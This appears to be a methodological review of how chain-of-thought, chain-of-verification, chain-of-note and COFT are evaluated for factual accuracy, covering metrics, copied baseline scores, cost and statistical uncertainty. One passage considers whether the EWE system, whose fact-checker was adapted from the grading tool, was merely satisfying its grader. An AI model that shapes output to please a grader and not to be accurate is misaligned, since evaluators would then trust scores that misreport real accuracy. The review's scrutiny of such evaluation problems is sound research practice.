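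The table also shows how F1 can mislead. When ChatGPT flagged a segment with chain-of-note, it was right about two thirds of the time, compared with about a third for retrieval. Chain-of-note still has the lower F1 because it found only about one error in ten. Chain-of-note is the better choice here for a user who wants few false alarms, and retrieval for one who wants to catch more errors, although both methods missed most of them.

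GPT-4 also flagged few segments, but its flags were far more accurate. With vanilla prompting on world knowledge, it found only 27.2% of the false segments, and 76.9% of its flags were correct. Its F1 of 40.2% is below that of a judge that flags everything, but it clearly had some ability to tell true segments from false ones.

Vicuna, by contrast, flagged most segments, about 360 of the 532 in Chen and colleagues' own results. This raised its F1 to 42.1%, far above ChatGPT's, but its precision was only 29.6%. They warn that its F1 makes it look better than it is. Balanced accuracy shows this more clearly. It averages the share of false segments that a model flags and the share of true segments that it leaves unflagged, so random flagging gives 50%, whatever proportion is flagged.

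The table gives balanced accuracy on world knowledge. The first three columns are from the FELM paper. The last two are estimates based on Lv and colleagues' precision and recall, and assume that 27.6% of their segments were false.

| World knowledge | Vanilla | Chain-of-thought | Retrieval | Chain-of-verification | Chain-of-note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 53.4% | 51.6% | 49.8% | about 64% | about 70% |
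| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 50.2% | 52.9% | about 54% | about 54% |
| GPT-4 | 62.0% | 66.5% | 68.2% | about 66% | about 67% |

By this measure, no method made ChatGPT much better than chance at judging its own world knowledge. For GPT-4, chain-of-thought, retrieval, chain-of-verification and chain-of-note each improved on vanilla prompting by four to six points. Vicuna seems to have gained a great deal from chain-of-verification and chain-of-note, which is surprising for the weakest of the three models. The prompts and scores behind the comparison give some reasons to doubt that gain.

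### What each method had to work with

The methods did not all receive the same information. With vanilla prompting and chain-of-thought, the model saw only the question and the segments. For retrieval, Chen and colleagues added the most relevant chunk of text from each web page that the annotators had used as evidence. COFT and chain-of-note also depend on reference text. Lv and colleagues don't say whether the model could see reference text with chain-of-verification.

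Chain-of-note adds both documents and notes to vanilla prompting, so its effect is better measured against retrieval, which adds documents without notes. On world knowledge, notes raised F1 by 7 points for Vicuna, lowered it by 7 for ChatGPT and made almost no difference for GPT-4. In the other two areas, they raised it for all three models, by 3 to 35 points. Annotators had picked documents that directly supported or contradicted the segments, and a search system would return less useful text.

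The chain-of-thought prompt was a poor test of reasoning before answering. Its instructions were to give a thought process only "for the segments with errors" and to write nothing if all the segments were correct. A model that follows these instructions must decide which segments are false before it reasons about them. The prompt therefore works much like a request to justify a verdict, which may explain why ChatGPT flagged even fewer segments than with vanilla prompting. When Chen and colleagues sampled nine responses and took a majority vote, ChatGPT still flagged only 12 of the world knowledge segments, five of which were false.

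Chen and colleagues also tried splitting each segment into separate claims and counting the segment as false if the model rejected any of them. Chain-of-verification also checks single facts, but here the model judged all the claims in one prompt. ChatGPT's F1 on world knowledge rose from 9.1% to 18.4%, but its balanced accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 51.0%. A segment with several claims has several chances to be flagged, so most of the F1 gain probably came from flagging more segments. GPT-4's F1 fell slightly, from 40.2% to 39.2%.

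A control experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests that the prompt format mattered a great deal for ChatGPT. They ran COFT with the same number of marks but placed them at random, so the marks didn't indicate what was important. The table shows F1 averaged over the three subject areas, with single words marked.

| Model | Retrieval | Chain-of-note | COFT, random marks | COFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
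| Vicuna-33B | 36.7% | 59.2% | 39.5% | 70.9% |
| ChatGPT | 20.9% | 23.2% | 52.3% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | 62.8% | 67.6% | 83.3% |

Random highlighting did much worse than real highlighting in this experiment, and Lv and colleagues conclude that it doesn't improve the results. But on ChatGPT it scored more than twice as high as retrieval or chain-of-note, so about half of COFT's lead over chain-of-note must come from something other than the choice of which words to highlight.

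The answer format is a more likely cause than the instruction to pay close attention to certain content. When Lv and colleagues added a similar sentence to the baseline prompts, ChatGPT's average for chain-of-note rose only from 23.2% to 23.7%. COFT's prompt requires a verdict on every segment. The prompt that Chen and colleagues used for retrieval requires the numbers of the faulty segments, or a single label if everything is correct, which makes it easy to approve the whole answer. COFT may also have given the model more of the reference text. Either way, ChatGPT could find many more errors than its baseline scores suggest.

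On world knowledge, COFT's scores are close to or above the estimated score of a single human annotator. The two annotators of each answer initially agreed on 81.5% of the segments and settled the rest by discussion. If each was right in half of the disagreements, a single annotator would have an F1 of about 83% against the final labels. With COFT, GPT-4 scored 87.3% and ChatGPT 81.6%. These scores are less remarkable because the reference text often contains the evidence that decided the label.

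### Copied scores and figures that don't match

Lv and colleagues ran only chain-of-verification, chain-of-note and COFT themselves. They took the vanilla, chain-of-thought and retrieval scores from the FELM paper, for which Chen and colleagues used versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 from March 2023. Lv and colleagues don't name the versions they used, so some of the differences between methods could come from different model versions.

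The copies also differ from the November 2023 version of the FELM paper. All nine sets of GPT-4 scores match it, but only six of the nine ChatGPT sets and one of the nine Vicuna sets do. Some of the mismatches follow.

| F1 | In the FELM paper | In Lv and colleagues' table |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B, world knowledge, vanilla | 42.1% | 34.5% |
| Vicuna-33B, world knowledge, retrieval | 41.2% | 48.7% |
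| Vicuna-33B, writing, chain-of-thought | 19.5% | 26.5% |
| ChatGPT, science, retrieval | 9.2% | 17.4% |

The difference changes the conclusion for Vicuna, whose world knowledge score rises by 14 points with retrieval in Lv and colleagues' table but falls by one point in the FELM paper. The reason may be that Lv and colleagues used an earlier version of FELM, since they list 567, 717 and 1,637 segments for the three areas, slightly more than the FELM paper does.

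The new science scores may come from only a handful of segments, because they all match simple fractions. With chain-of-verification, GPT-4's precision and recall were 83.3% and 55.6%, or 5/6 and 5/9. With chain-of-note they were 75.0% and 60.0%, or 3/4 and 3/5. ChatGPT's were 1/8 and 1/3 with chain-of-verification, and 1/4 and 1/6 with chain-of-note. Larger samples can produce such fractions too, but the 101 false science segments in the FELM paper can't give a recall of 60.0%, because 60 of them would be 59.4% and 61 would be 60.4%. The apparent doubling of GPT-4's science score, from 34.7% with retrieval to 66.7%, is therefore weak evidence for either scheme.

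COFT's own figures also vary between tables. Its F1 for ChatGPT on writing is 81.1% in the main results and 75.2% in the table of component tests. In another test, which replaces Llama 7B with a very small model, all 27 figures for GPT-4 are identical to those for ChatGPT, which must be a copying error. COFT still has a large lead on FELM, but differences of a few points between methods mean little.

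### Answering questions from noisy documents

Lv and colleagues' question-answering test comes closer to measuring whether a scheme reduces factual errors, because the model writes the answers itself. They left out questions for which the search found no relevant document or retrieved 1,500 words or fewer. This left 1,477 questions from Natural Questions, 5,148 from TriviaQA and 1,073 from WebQuestions. They used noise ratios from 0% to 80% and put the relevant and irrelevant documents in random order.

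The table gives exact match in per cent. The first figure in each cell is for a noise ratio of 80% and the second is for 0%.

| Model and question set | Vanilla | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Chain-of-note | COFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B, Natural Questions | 15.7, 21.5 | 17.2, 24.5 | 16.4, 25.7 | 16.2, 24.2 | 19.7, 26.7 |
| Vicuna-33B, TriviaQA | 42.4, 56.9 | 43.1, 57.6 | 45.2, 59.4 | 46.8, 58.9 | 49.2, 59.8 |
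| Vicuna-33B, WebQuestions | 9.2, 22.8 | 9.6, 20.4 | 11.7, 25.8 | 10.5, 24.6 | 13.8, 26.5 |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 25.9, 49.8 | 24.5, 51.6 | 27.1, 44.8 | 23.9, 50.6 | 33.6, 53.9 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 67.4, 75.5 | 69.6, 75.3 | 68.8, 75.4 | 68.5, 78.7 | 74.3, 79.2 |
| ChatGPT, WebQuestions | 13.9, 35.4 | 13.8, 35.5 | 24.4, 34.5 | 17.2, 35.5 | 27.6, 38.7 |
| GPT-4, Natural Questions | 53.3, 63.5 | 54.1, 63.8 | 53.4, 59.6 | 54.3, 63.2 | 57.3, 64.3 |
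| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 45.3, 62.5 | 49.6, 62.5 | 44.5, 62.2 | 50.8, 59.8 | 54.4, 66.7 |
| GPT-4, WebQuestions | 19.7, 19.4 | 20.7, 22.6 | 16.7, 23.3 | 6.9, 16.8 | 24.6, 29.7 |

Vicuna gained a little from each scheme on average. Chain-of-thought added less than one point at either noise ratio. Chain-of-verification added 2.0 points at 80% noise and 3.2 at 0%, and chain-of-note added about 2.1 at both. Any single difference of two or three points on Natural Questions or WebQuestions could be due to chance, but chain-of-verification and chain-of-note beat vanilla prompting in all six of Vicuna's comparisons.

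Notes didn't help Vicuna more when more of the documents were irrelevant, as they should have if they helped mainly by filtering out such documents. This agrees with what Yu and colleagues found after training Llama 2 to take notes. Its gain rose sharply only when every document was irrelevant. Lv and colleagues stopped at 80% irrelevant documents, so one would expect their test to show a small gain.

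ChatGPT's results are mixed. Chain-of-verification raised its WebQuestions score at 80% noise from 13.9% to 24.4%, the largest gain from any of the three schemes in the table. But vanilla prompting did unusually badly in that condition. At 60% noise, vanilla prompting scored 33.7% and chain-of-verification 35.7%. On Natural Questions with no noise, chain-of-verification lowered exact match by five points, possibly because a draft based on five relevant documents is usually right, so the checks can spoil more answers than they can correct. The scoring rule may also explain the drop.

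Document order affected ChatGPT's score more than most of the schemes did. In a separate test on Natural Questions, Lv and colleagues moved the one document with the answer through five positions. With vanilla prompting, ChatGPT's exact match was 28.1% when that document came first and 20.5% when it came third. GPT-4 was less sensitive to the order, falling only from 54.5% to 51.6%. At 80% noise, none of the three schemes changed ChatGPT's score on Natural Questions by more than two points.

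### Does exact match explain the conflict?

Yu and colleagues found that chain-of-note gave GPT-4 the best score on all three question sets, though often by a small margin. In Lv and colleagues' test, chain-of-note lowered GPT-4's exact match on WebQuestions from 19.7% to 6.9% at 80% noise, or about 137 fewer matches. Yu and colleagues scored GPT-4 by substring accuracy, which, unlike exact match, doesn't penalise the extra words a model may well add after writing notes.

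Wordy replies seem to have affected all the GPT-4 scores on this set. With vanilla prompting and no noise, when every document contained the answer, GPT-4 had an exact match of only 19.4%, compared with 35.4% for ChatGPT, a weaker model. GPT-4's score also didn't fall when four fifths of the documents were irrelevant, though it should have if exact match were a good measure of how often GPT-4 found the answer. Under Yu and colleagues' more lenient scoring, GPT-4 got 56.8% on WebQuestions with ordinary search results.

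F1 gives partial credit for the right words, so it can serve as a rough test of whether replies become wrong or only longer. It should fall about as much as exact match if they become wrong, but less if they only become longer, as it did for the wordy answer about Tommy Morgan. The table shows how some scores changed from vanilla prompting.

| Case | Change in exact match | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
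| ChatGPT, Natural Questions, 80% noise, chain-of-note | −2.0 | +6.2 |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions, 0% noise, chain-of-verification | −5.0 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4, WebQuestions, 80% noise, chain-of-verification | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4, WebQuestions, 80% noise, chain-of-note | −12.8 | −6.8 |
| GPT-4, WebQuestions, 0% noise, chain-of-note | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA, 0% noise, chain-of-note | −2.7 | −4.7 |

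In the first three cases, the replies shared more words with the accepted answers but matched them exactly less often. The simplest explanation is that the schemes made the replies longer without making them less accurate. On Natural Questions at 80% noise, chain-of-note therefore appears to hurt ChatGPT when measured by exact match and clearly help it when measured by word overlap. Longer replies could also explain chain-of-verification's apparent five-point loss.

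The cause of GPT-4's sharp drop on WebQuestions is less clear. F1 fell by about half as much as exact match, which could happen if the model put its correct answers into short sentences, or if half of the lost answers became wrong and the other half changed only slightly. The results across noise ratios suggest that longer replies explain at least part of the fall. As noise rose from 0% to 80%, exact match with chain-of-note dropped from 16.8% to 6.9%, while F1 dropped only from 36.2% to 31.9%. When most of the documents are irrelevant, the model has more to explain in its notes, and some of that explanation may end up in the answer.

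In the last two rows of the table, F1 fell by more than exact match did, so exact match can't be the whole explanation. Longer replies could still be responsible, since F1 penalises them too. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) found that, among answers that people judged correct but F1 scored low, 60.8% were simply more elaborate than the reference. But mistakes would also lower F1. Rescoring the replies by substring accuracy, or having people read them, would settle the question.

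Other work confirms that exact match rejects many correct answers. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), people accepted 493 answers from Natural Questions that exact match had rejected. About a tenth of these contained the accepted answer within an explanation. Using GPT-4 as the judge cut wrongly rejected answers to 137. The problem persists in current benchmarks such as *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, which describes models losing points for writing "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", or for using a different kind of dash in "2-6". One of its questions went from 0 to 27 correct answers among 28 models after its designers made it multiple choice, though the list of options may also have made it easier.

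More lenient scoring would not be enough for these schemes, because notes and checks can add false statements around a correct answer. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) proposes separating correct answers with valid extra detail from those with invented detail. Exact match gives no credit to either kind, while substring accuracy gives both full credit.

Training is another reason the two papers disagree. Yu and colleagues did use exact match for Llama 2, and notes still helped, but they had trained that model on examples that end in a short answer. Lv and colleagues only prompted their models, so the models had not been trained to keep the notes separate from the answer.

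The wording of the prompts matters for the same reason, but Lv and colleagues print only COFT's prompts and refer readers to their code for more detail. The paper doesn't show the prompts for chain-of-verification or chain-of-note, or say whether the notes were removed before scoring. COFT's question-answering prompt calls for simple words and no explanation. If the baselines received the same instruction, it would have discouraged the notes and reasoning steps they depend on. If they didn't, COFT had an advantage under exact match that didn't come from highlighting.

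### Reading comprehension

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the problem with wordy answers, because the scorer only needs to check which option the model chose. Lv and colleagues used RACE, a set of English exam questions for Chinese school students. Each question comes with a passage that contains the information needed to answer it, and they kept the longest 70% of the passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

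| Model and exam | Vanilla | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Chain-of-note | COFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B, high school | 44.8 | 43.7 | 56.8 | 51.7 | 68.4 |
| Vicuna-33B, middle school | 74.2 | 76.6 | 78.2 | 75.7 | 81.3 |
| ChatGPT, high school | 65.6 | 56.3 | 54.5 | 59.4 | 73.4 |
| ChatGPT, middle school | 81.6 | 81.6 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4, high school | 78.9 | 87.9 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 89.1 |
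| GPT-4, middle school | 88.4 | 88.6 | 89.7 | 86.2 | 89.9 |

On the high school exam, the best of the three schemes was different for each model. Chain-of-verification raised Vicuna's score by 12 points, chain-of-thought raised GPT-4's by 9, and all three schemes lowered ChatGPT's by 6 to 11. These differences are too large to be due to chance if Lv and colleagues used most of the exam's roughly 3,500 test questions. On the middle school exam, no scheme changed any model's score by more than 4 points.

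Chain-of-note is of little use on this task, because there is only one passage and it is always relevant. ChatGPT's losses are harder to explain. Its middle school scores didn't fall, as they should have if the schemes had merely produced replies that the scorer couldn't read. The high school passages are longer and many of the questions ask what a reader can infer, so ChatGPT may have reasoned its way from a correct first choice to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues saw something similar on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice set, where ChatGPT's accuracy fell by half when they asked it to review its answers.

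Vicuna received one worked example with each question, which may have helped it follow the longer procedures. Its vanilla score of 44.8% also left more room for improvement than GPT-4's 78.9%. But starting scores can't fully explain the gains, since chain-of-thought raised GPT-4's score by nine points and lowered ChatGPT's by nine on the same questions, even though ChatGPT started 13 points lower.

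## What a comparison with these baselines can show

Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's score and lowered ChatGPT's on the same high school exam, so a new method could well beat it on one model and lose to it on the other. Even on a single model, beating one of the three schemes shows little if the new method used more computation, had better documents or was compared with a weak version of the baseline.

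### Calls, text and time

The table counts the calls to the model for one question, with q verification questions and k documents.

| Prompt | Calls | Calls if q = 10 | Extra text the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 1 | 1 | None |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | 1 | Reasoning |
| Chain-of-note | 1 | 1 | k notes |
| Chain-of-verification, joint | 3 | 3 | Draft, q questions, q answers |
| Chain-of-verification, factored | q + 3 | 13 | Draft, q questions, q answers |
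| Chain-of-verification, factor+revise | 2q + 3 | 23 | The same, plus q comparisons |

The number of calls is only a rough measure of computation, because the model also has to read each prompt. In the original experiments, every prompt began with worked examples, so a factored check of ten facts meant reading 13 sets of examples. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the separate checks can run in parallel, which would cut the user's wait to about the length of four calls.

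Lv and colleagues timed the methods on FELM, where the model judges the segments of a finished answer. The table gives the average time per answer in seconds.

| Model | Vanilla | Chain-of-thought | Retrieval | COFT | Chain-of-note | Chain-of-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.86 | 4.15 | 4.45 | 4.50 | 5.13 | 7.24 |
| GPT-4 | 5.14 | 5.33 | 5.74 | 5.81 | 6.68 | 10.22 |

COFT was faster than chain-of-note and chain-of-verification, so extra running time doesn't explain its lead over them. Chain-of-thought added only 0.29 seconds for ChatGPT, which probably means ChatGPT wrote little reasoning. Chain-of-note took about a third longer than vanilla prompting, far less than the twentyfold increase that Yu and colleagues measured when Llama 2 wrote notes. ChatGPT may have written shorter notes, or the fixed delay of each call over the internet may have made the proportional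 increase smaller.

Chain-of-verification took a surprisingly short 7.24 seconds. Lv and colleagues don't name the variant they used. The FELM answers have between six and seven segments on average, so the factored variant would need nine or ten calls to ask one question per segment. If the calls ran one after another and each took as long as a vanilla call, the total would be about 37 seconds. The measured time would fit the joint prompt better, or short checks that ran in parallel.

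### What else the same budget could buy

A simple baseline is to use the same number of model calls to sample several answers and take the majority. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right in 60% of attempts. The majority of 13 independent attempts is then right 77% of the time, so a method that makes 13 calls should have to beat 77%, not 60%. If the model is right in only 40% of attempts, voting lowers its accuracy to 23%. Voting is still a strong baseline in practice. Huang and colleagues found that a vote over nine responses beat a debate that used the same number.

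The vote needs some randomness in the sampling. Dhuliawala et al. and Lv et al. both had the model always choose the most likely next word, which gives nearly the same answer each time a prompt is repeated. For list questions, the experimenter can apply the vote to individual items instead of whole answers, for example by keeping each name that appears in at least half of the lists.

Whether two methods use equal resources depends on how those resources are measured. Chain-of-verification takes about as long as two vanilla answers in Lv and colleagues' timings, and two answers are too few for a useful vote. But its factored variant with ten questions uses as many model calls as 13 vanilla answers. The measure has to be stated for a comparison to be fair, and the total amount of text that the model reads and writes is usually closest to what a user pays for.

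Methods that use documents also need a limit on how much text they add to the prompt. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) adds the best-matching pieces of text until the prompt reaches a fixed size, such as 10,000 tokens. Another of its baselines retrieves pieces in the same way but puts them back in their original order. With the same limit, both prompts are the same length and contain the same evidence, so a difference in score must come from the order.

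### Which methods had documents

Chain-of-thought and standard chain-of-verification use no documents, so a method that searches may beat them simply because the answer is in its prompt.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) include enough baselines in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* to show how much this matters. Their system, EWE, pauses while writing to retrieve new passages and check its latest sentences, then deletes and rewrites any sentence in which it finds an error. They scored long answers with VeriScore, which checks separate claims against Google results and combines precision and recall into an F1 score. The table shows simple averages over four sets of prompts.

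| Llama 3.1 70B with | F1 | EWE's lead |
|---|---|---|
| No added method | 54.3 | 9.1 |
| Chain-of-verification | 53.1 | 10.3 |
| Chain-of-verification with passages | 55.6 | 7.8 |
| Plain retrieval | 59.8 | 3.6 |
| EWE | 63.4 | – |

EWE scores ten points higher than chain-of-verification but less than four points higher than plain retrieval, which only puts passages in the prompt. About two thirds of its apparent advantage over chain-of-verification therefore disappears against plain retrieval. The comparison with chain-of-verification was unequal even when passages were added, because the model received them only in the verification step and still wrote its draft from memory.

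EWE also had an advantage over plain retrieval because its fact-checker is adapted from VeriScore, the tool that graded the answers. EWE could therefore correct claims that the grader would reject. To check whether this mattered, Chen, Li and colleagues had people judge sentences from both systems. VeriScore agreed with the human judgements slightly more for EWE than for plain retrieval, which suggests that EWE wasn't just satisfying the grader, but this is based on only 95 usable judgements.

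Giving every method the same documents makes a comparison fairer, though the format can still differ. *Chain of Evidence* (2026) gives all its baselines the same five documents. For slides and similar material, however, the baselines use text extracted from the pages, while the new method uses screenshots. The baselines may therefore miss information in the layout or charts.

Testing vanilla prompting both with and without the documents that the scheme receives is the cleanest way to separate the effect of the documents from that of the scheme.

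### One name, several procedures

In a paper's list of baselines, "CoVe" may refer to the joint prompt or to one of the stronger variants that hide the draft, and "CoN" may refer to the five-step prompt or to the trained model.

The version of a baseline used for comparison can determine whether a new method appears better. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) had ChatGPT judge whether summaries contained claims that the source document didn't support. It was right 63.3% of the time when it listed and checked all the claims in one prompt, and 71.2% of the time when each claim had a separate prompt. The test had 4,000 items, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A new method that scored 67% would beat the first version by about four points and lose to the second by about the same amount.

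A bad prompt can distort a comparison even more. In the same test, GPT-4 scored 30.9% with a published few-shot prompt and 75.5% with chain-of-thought. Random guessing would score about 50%, so something must have gone wrong with the few-shot prompt, and about 19 points of the 45-point gain only bring GPT-4 back up to chance. George and Stuhlmüller checked their code by running it on ChatGPT and got close to the published result, so the prompt failed on GPT-4 even though it worked tolerably on ChatGPT.

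They also had GPT-4 correct its own summaries of scientific papers. When it looked for false claims in the whole summary at once, the number of detected errors per summary rose from 1.55 to 2.13. When it checked sentence by sentence, the number fell from 1.26 to 0.69. They don't explain why the starting figures differ. A researcher who tried only one of these procedures would conclude that self-correction either reduces errors or adds them, depending on the procedure.

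Model size can matter as much as the variant. Chen, Li and colleagues used factor+revise, the best variant in the original chain-of-verification paper, in code they adapted from a third party. It lowered the average F1 of Llama 3.1 70B by about one point, but lowered that of the 8-billion-parameter version from 52.1 to 39.8. The smaller model may have been unable to follow the steps, or the adapted prompts may have suited it badly. Either way, a method could beat chain-of-verification on the smaller model and still score lower than the unmodified model.

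Recent papers still use different baselines. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) train a model to check itself in a way that resembles chain-of-verification. The model drafts an answer, writes and answers a checking question, answers the original question again and declines if its two answers conflict. The table compares this paper's baselines with those of three other papers.

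| Paper | Baseline | How it works | Problem for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues (2025) | Chain-of-verification | One stage both answers the questions and recommends changes | To recommend changes, the model needs the draft, so it may also see the draft while answering |
| Joseph (2025) | Chain-of-verification | Separate answers from memory | The new method has documents, and the paper prints no prompts |
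| *Chain of Evidence* (2026) | Chain-of-thought with repeated searches | Same five documents for every method | Baselines read extracted text, and the new method reads images |
| Altinisik and colleagues (2026) | Self-consistency, and training to decline | Self-consistency declines when sampled answers disagree | A stronger model wrote the checking questions for the new method's training |

These choices are all reasonable, but wins in different papers can't be combined as if they were against the same baseline. Some published results aren't evidence at all. In *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification*, García, Shi and Feng (2025) present a method that appears to beat chain-of-thought on every task, but they describe their own experimental results as "fabricated".

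### How far chance can move a score

Many of these tests use a few hundred questions. If a method gets a share p of n questions right, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a method answers 180 of 300 questions correctly, its accuracy is 60% ± 5.5 points, a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 66%. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 9,200 questions.

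Comparing two methods on the same questions is more precise, since both face the same easy and hard ones. Let b be the number of questions that only the new method gets right, and c the number that only the baseline gets right. Then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the new method gets 195 of the 300 questions right, five points more than the baseline. If b = 30 and c = 15, the interval for the difference runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points, and the new method is probably better. If b = 60 and c = 45, the lead is still five points, but the interval runs from −1.7 to 11.7, so the two may be equally good. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which case applies if a paper reports only those scores.

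Questions or segments that belong together provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Lv and colleagues list 1,637 segments in the writing part of FELM, from only 136 answers. If ChatGPT got the subject wrong at the start of an answer, several of that answer's segments are likely to be false. A standard correction divides the number of segments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of segments per answer (about 12 here) and ρ measures how similar the segments of one answer are, from 0 to 1. If ρ were 0.2, the 1,637 segments would provide about as much information as 510 independent ones.

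Running many comparisons also produces some wins by chance. Lv and colleagues' question-answering test compares any two methods 45 times, across three models, three question sets and five noise ratios. If the two methods were equally good, about two of the 45 differences would still be significant at the usual 5% level.

Some papers report the uncertainty in their results. Cheng and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the models on their leaderboard, and *Where Does Robustness Live?* uses a paired test to compare its method with the best baseline. These methods can show that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but they can't detect a badly chosen prompt or a missing document.

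### Higher precision from saying less

A method can raise precision by answering fewer questions or making fewer claims, without any gain in the model's knowledge. Altinisik and colleagues separate this effect from a gain in knowledge by counting right, wrong and declined answers. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on TriviaQA. The last column, right minus wrong, is calculated from their figures.

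| Qwen2.5-3B | Right | Wrong | Precision | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 55.5% | 40.5% | 57.8% | 15.0 |
| Training to decline | 33.5% | 5.7% | 85.5% | 27.8 |
| Self-consistency | 14.8% | 1.7% | 89.6% | 13.1 |
| Learned self-checking | 50.0% | 13.7% | 78.5% | 36.3 |

Self-consistency has the highest precision of the three methods and would look like the best one if a paper reported only precision, but it answered only about one question in six. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, it scored slightly worse than the unmodified model. Learned self-checking has the lowest precision of the three but the best balance of right and wrong answers, because it kept most of the right ones.

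Self-consistency did better on the larger Gemma 2 9B, where it cut wrong answers from 22.0% to 11.3% while right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.0%. Learned self-checking was close, with 74.3% right and 9.7% wrong. The result for one small model is therefore a poor reason to dismiss self-consistency as a baseline.

To compare methods built on the same model, Altinisik and colleagues define recall as

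right answers / (right answers + questions that only the unmodified model answered correctly because the new one declines)

Under this measure, a method that declines to answer too readily loses recall. Changing a right answer to a wrong one lowers its precision but not its recall.

VeriScore penalises brevity in long-form answers by measuring recall against a target number of facts, which was 55 for one of the sets that Chen, Li and colleagues used. With that target, an answer with 40 supported claims out of 55 has a precision, recall and F1 of 73%. A shorter answer with 22 supported claims out of 25 has a precision of 88%, but its recall is 22/55, or 40%, so its F1 is only 55%, even though it would score higher than the longer answer on FActScore.

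Chen, Li and colleagues noticed this pattern in chain-of-verification, whose answers were often shorter, with high precision but much lower recall. GPT-4o, judging helpfulness, preferred them to the unmodified 70-billion-parameter model's answers only about a third of the time. The shorter answers may suit someone who needs a few reliable facts, but probably not someone who asked for a detailed overview.

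### A loss that closed-book tests miss

Some methods for improving factual accuracy also make a model less likely to follow the text it is given. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2025) tested five methods on Llama 2 Chat. DoLa, CD and ICD change how the model picks its next word by comparing two sets of probabilities, such as those from a late and an early layer of the network. ITI and TruthX change the model's internal activations as it writes.

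The researchers supplied facts that contradicted what the model had learned and asked questions that depended on them. In one example, they told the model that Stan Lee created the show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German, then asked for the official language of the country where the show's creator's spouse is a citizen. The expected answer is German. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with ten worked examples in the prompts for this test.

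| Llama 2 7B Chat | FActScore | Followed the supplied facts | The same, with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.8% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| DoLa | 61.3% | 66.5% | 62.5% |
| ICD | 66.3% | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| ITI | 62.4% | 67.5% | 65.7% |
| TruthX | 65.3% | 32.7% | 26.5% |

The methods changed FActScore by at most a few points in either direction, but all of them greatly reduced how often the model followed the supplied facts. TruthX raised one measure of accuracy on TruthfulQA from 37.6% to 54.2%, but it also caused by far the largest drop in following the supplied facts. Tests on 13-billion-parameter models, which included CD, showed the same pattern. A version of the test that split each question into single steps showed it too, so the methods are unlikely to have merely damaged the model's ability to combine facts.

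Bi and colleagues didn't test chain-of-verification or chain-of-note. They used chain-of-thought only as a prompt setting, and it slightly helped the unmodified models. Their result is therefore not evidence that the three prompting schemes have this side effect, but it does show that a closed-book benchmark can fail to detect a serious loss. A method that makes a model rely more on its memory may score well on such a benchmark and then do badly with a search system.

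The test also counts an answer as correct if it follows the prompt, even when the prompt is false. That standard is right when the supplied text is newer than the model's training data, but wrong when a search has returned a misleading page, which is when chain-of-note is supposed to help. A study of chain-of-note would need both kinds of document, because a model could pass a test with only one kind by always trusting the text or always ignoring it.

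### What to report

| Baseline | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | The exact prompt; whether the vanilla answers also contained reasoning; how the scorer found the final answer; the result of a majority vote at equal cost |
| Chain-of-verification | The variant and its prompts; the number of questions and calls; which steps had documents; how many correct and wrong items the checks removed |
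| Chain-of-note | Prompt or trained model; the number of documents and the noise ratio; vanilla scores with the same documents and with none; whether the model could reply "unknown" and whether the scorer saw the notes |
| All three | The model version; right, wrong and declined answers; length; the number of questions and a confidence interval for the difference |
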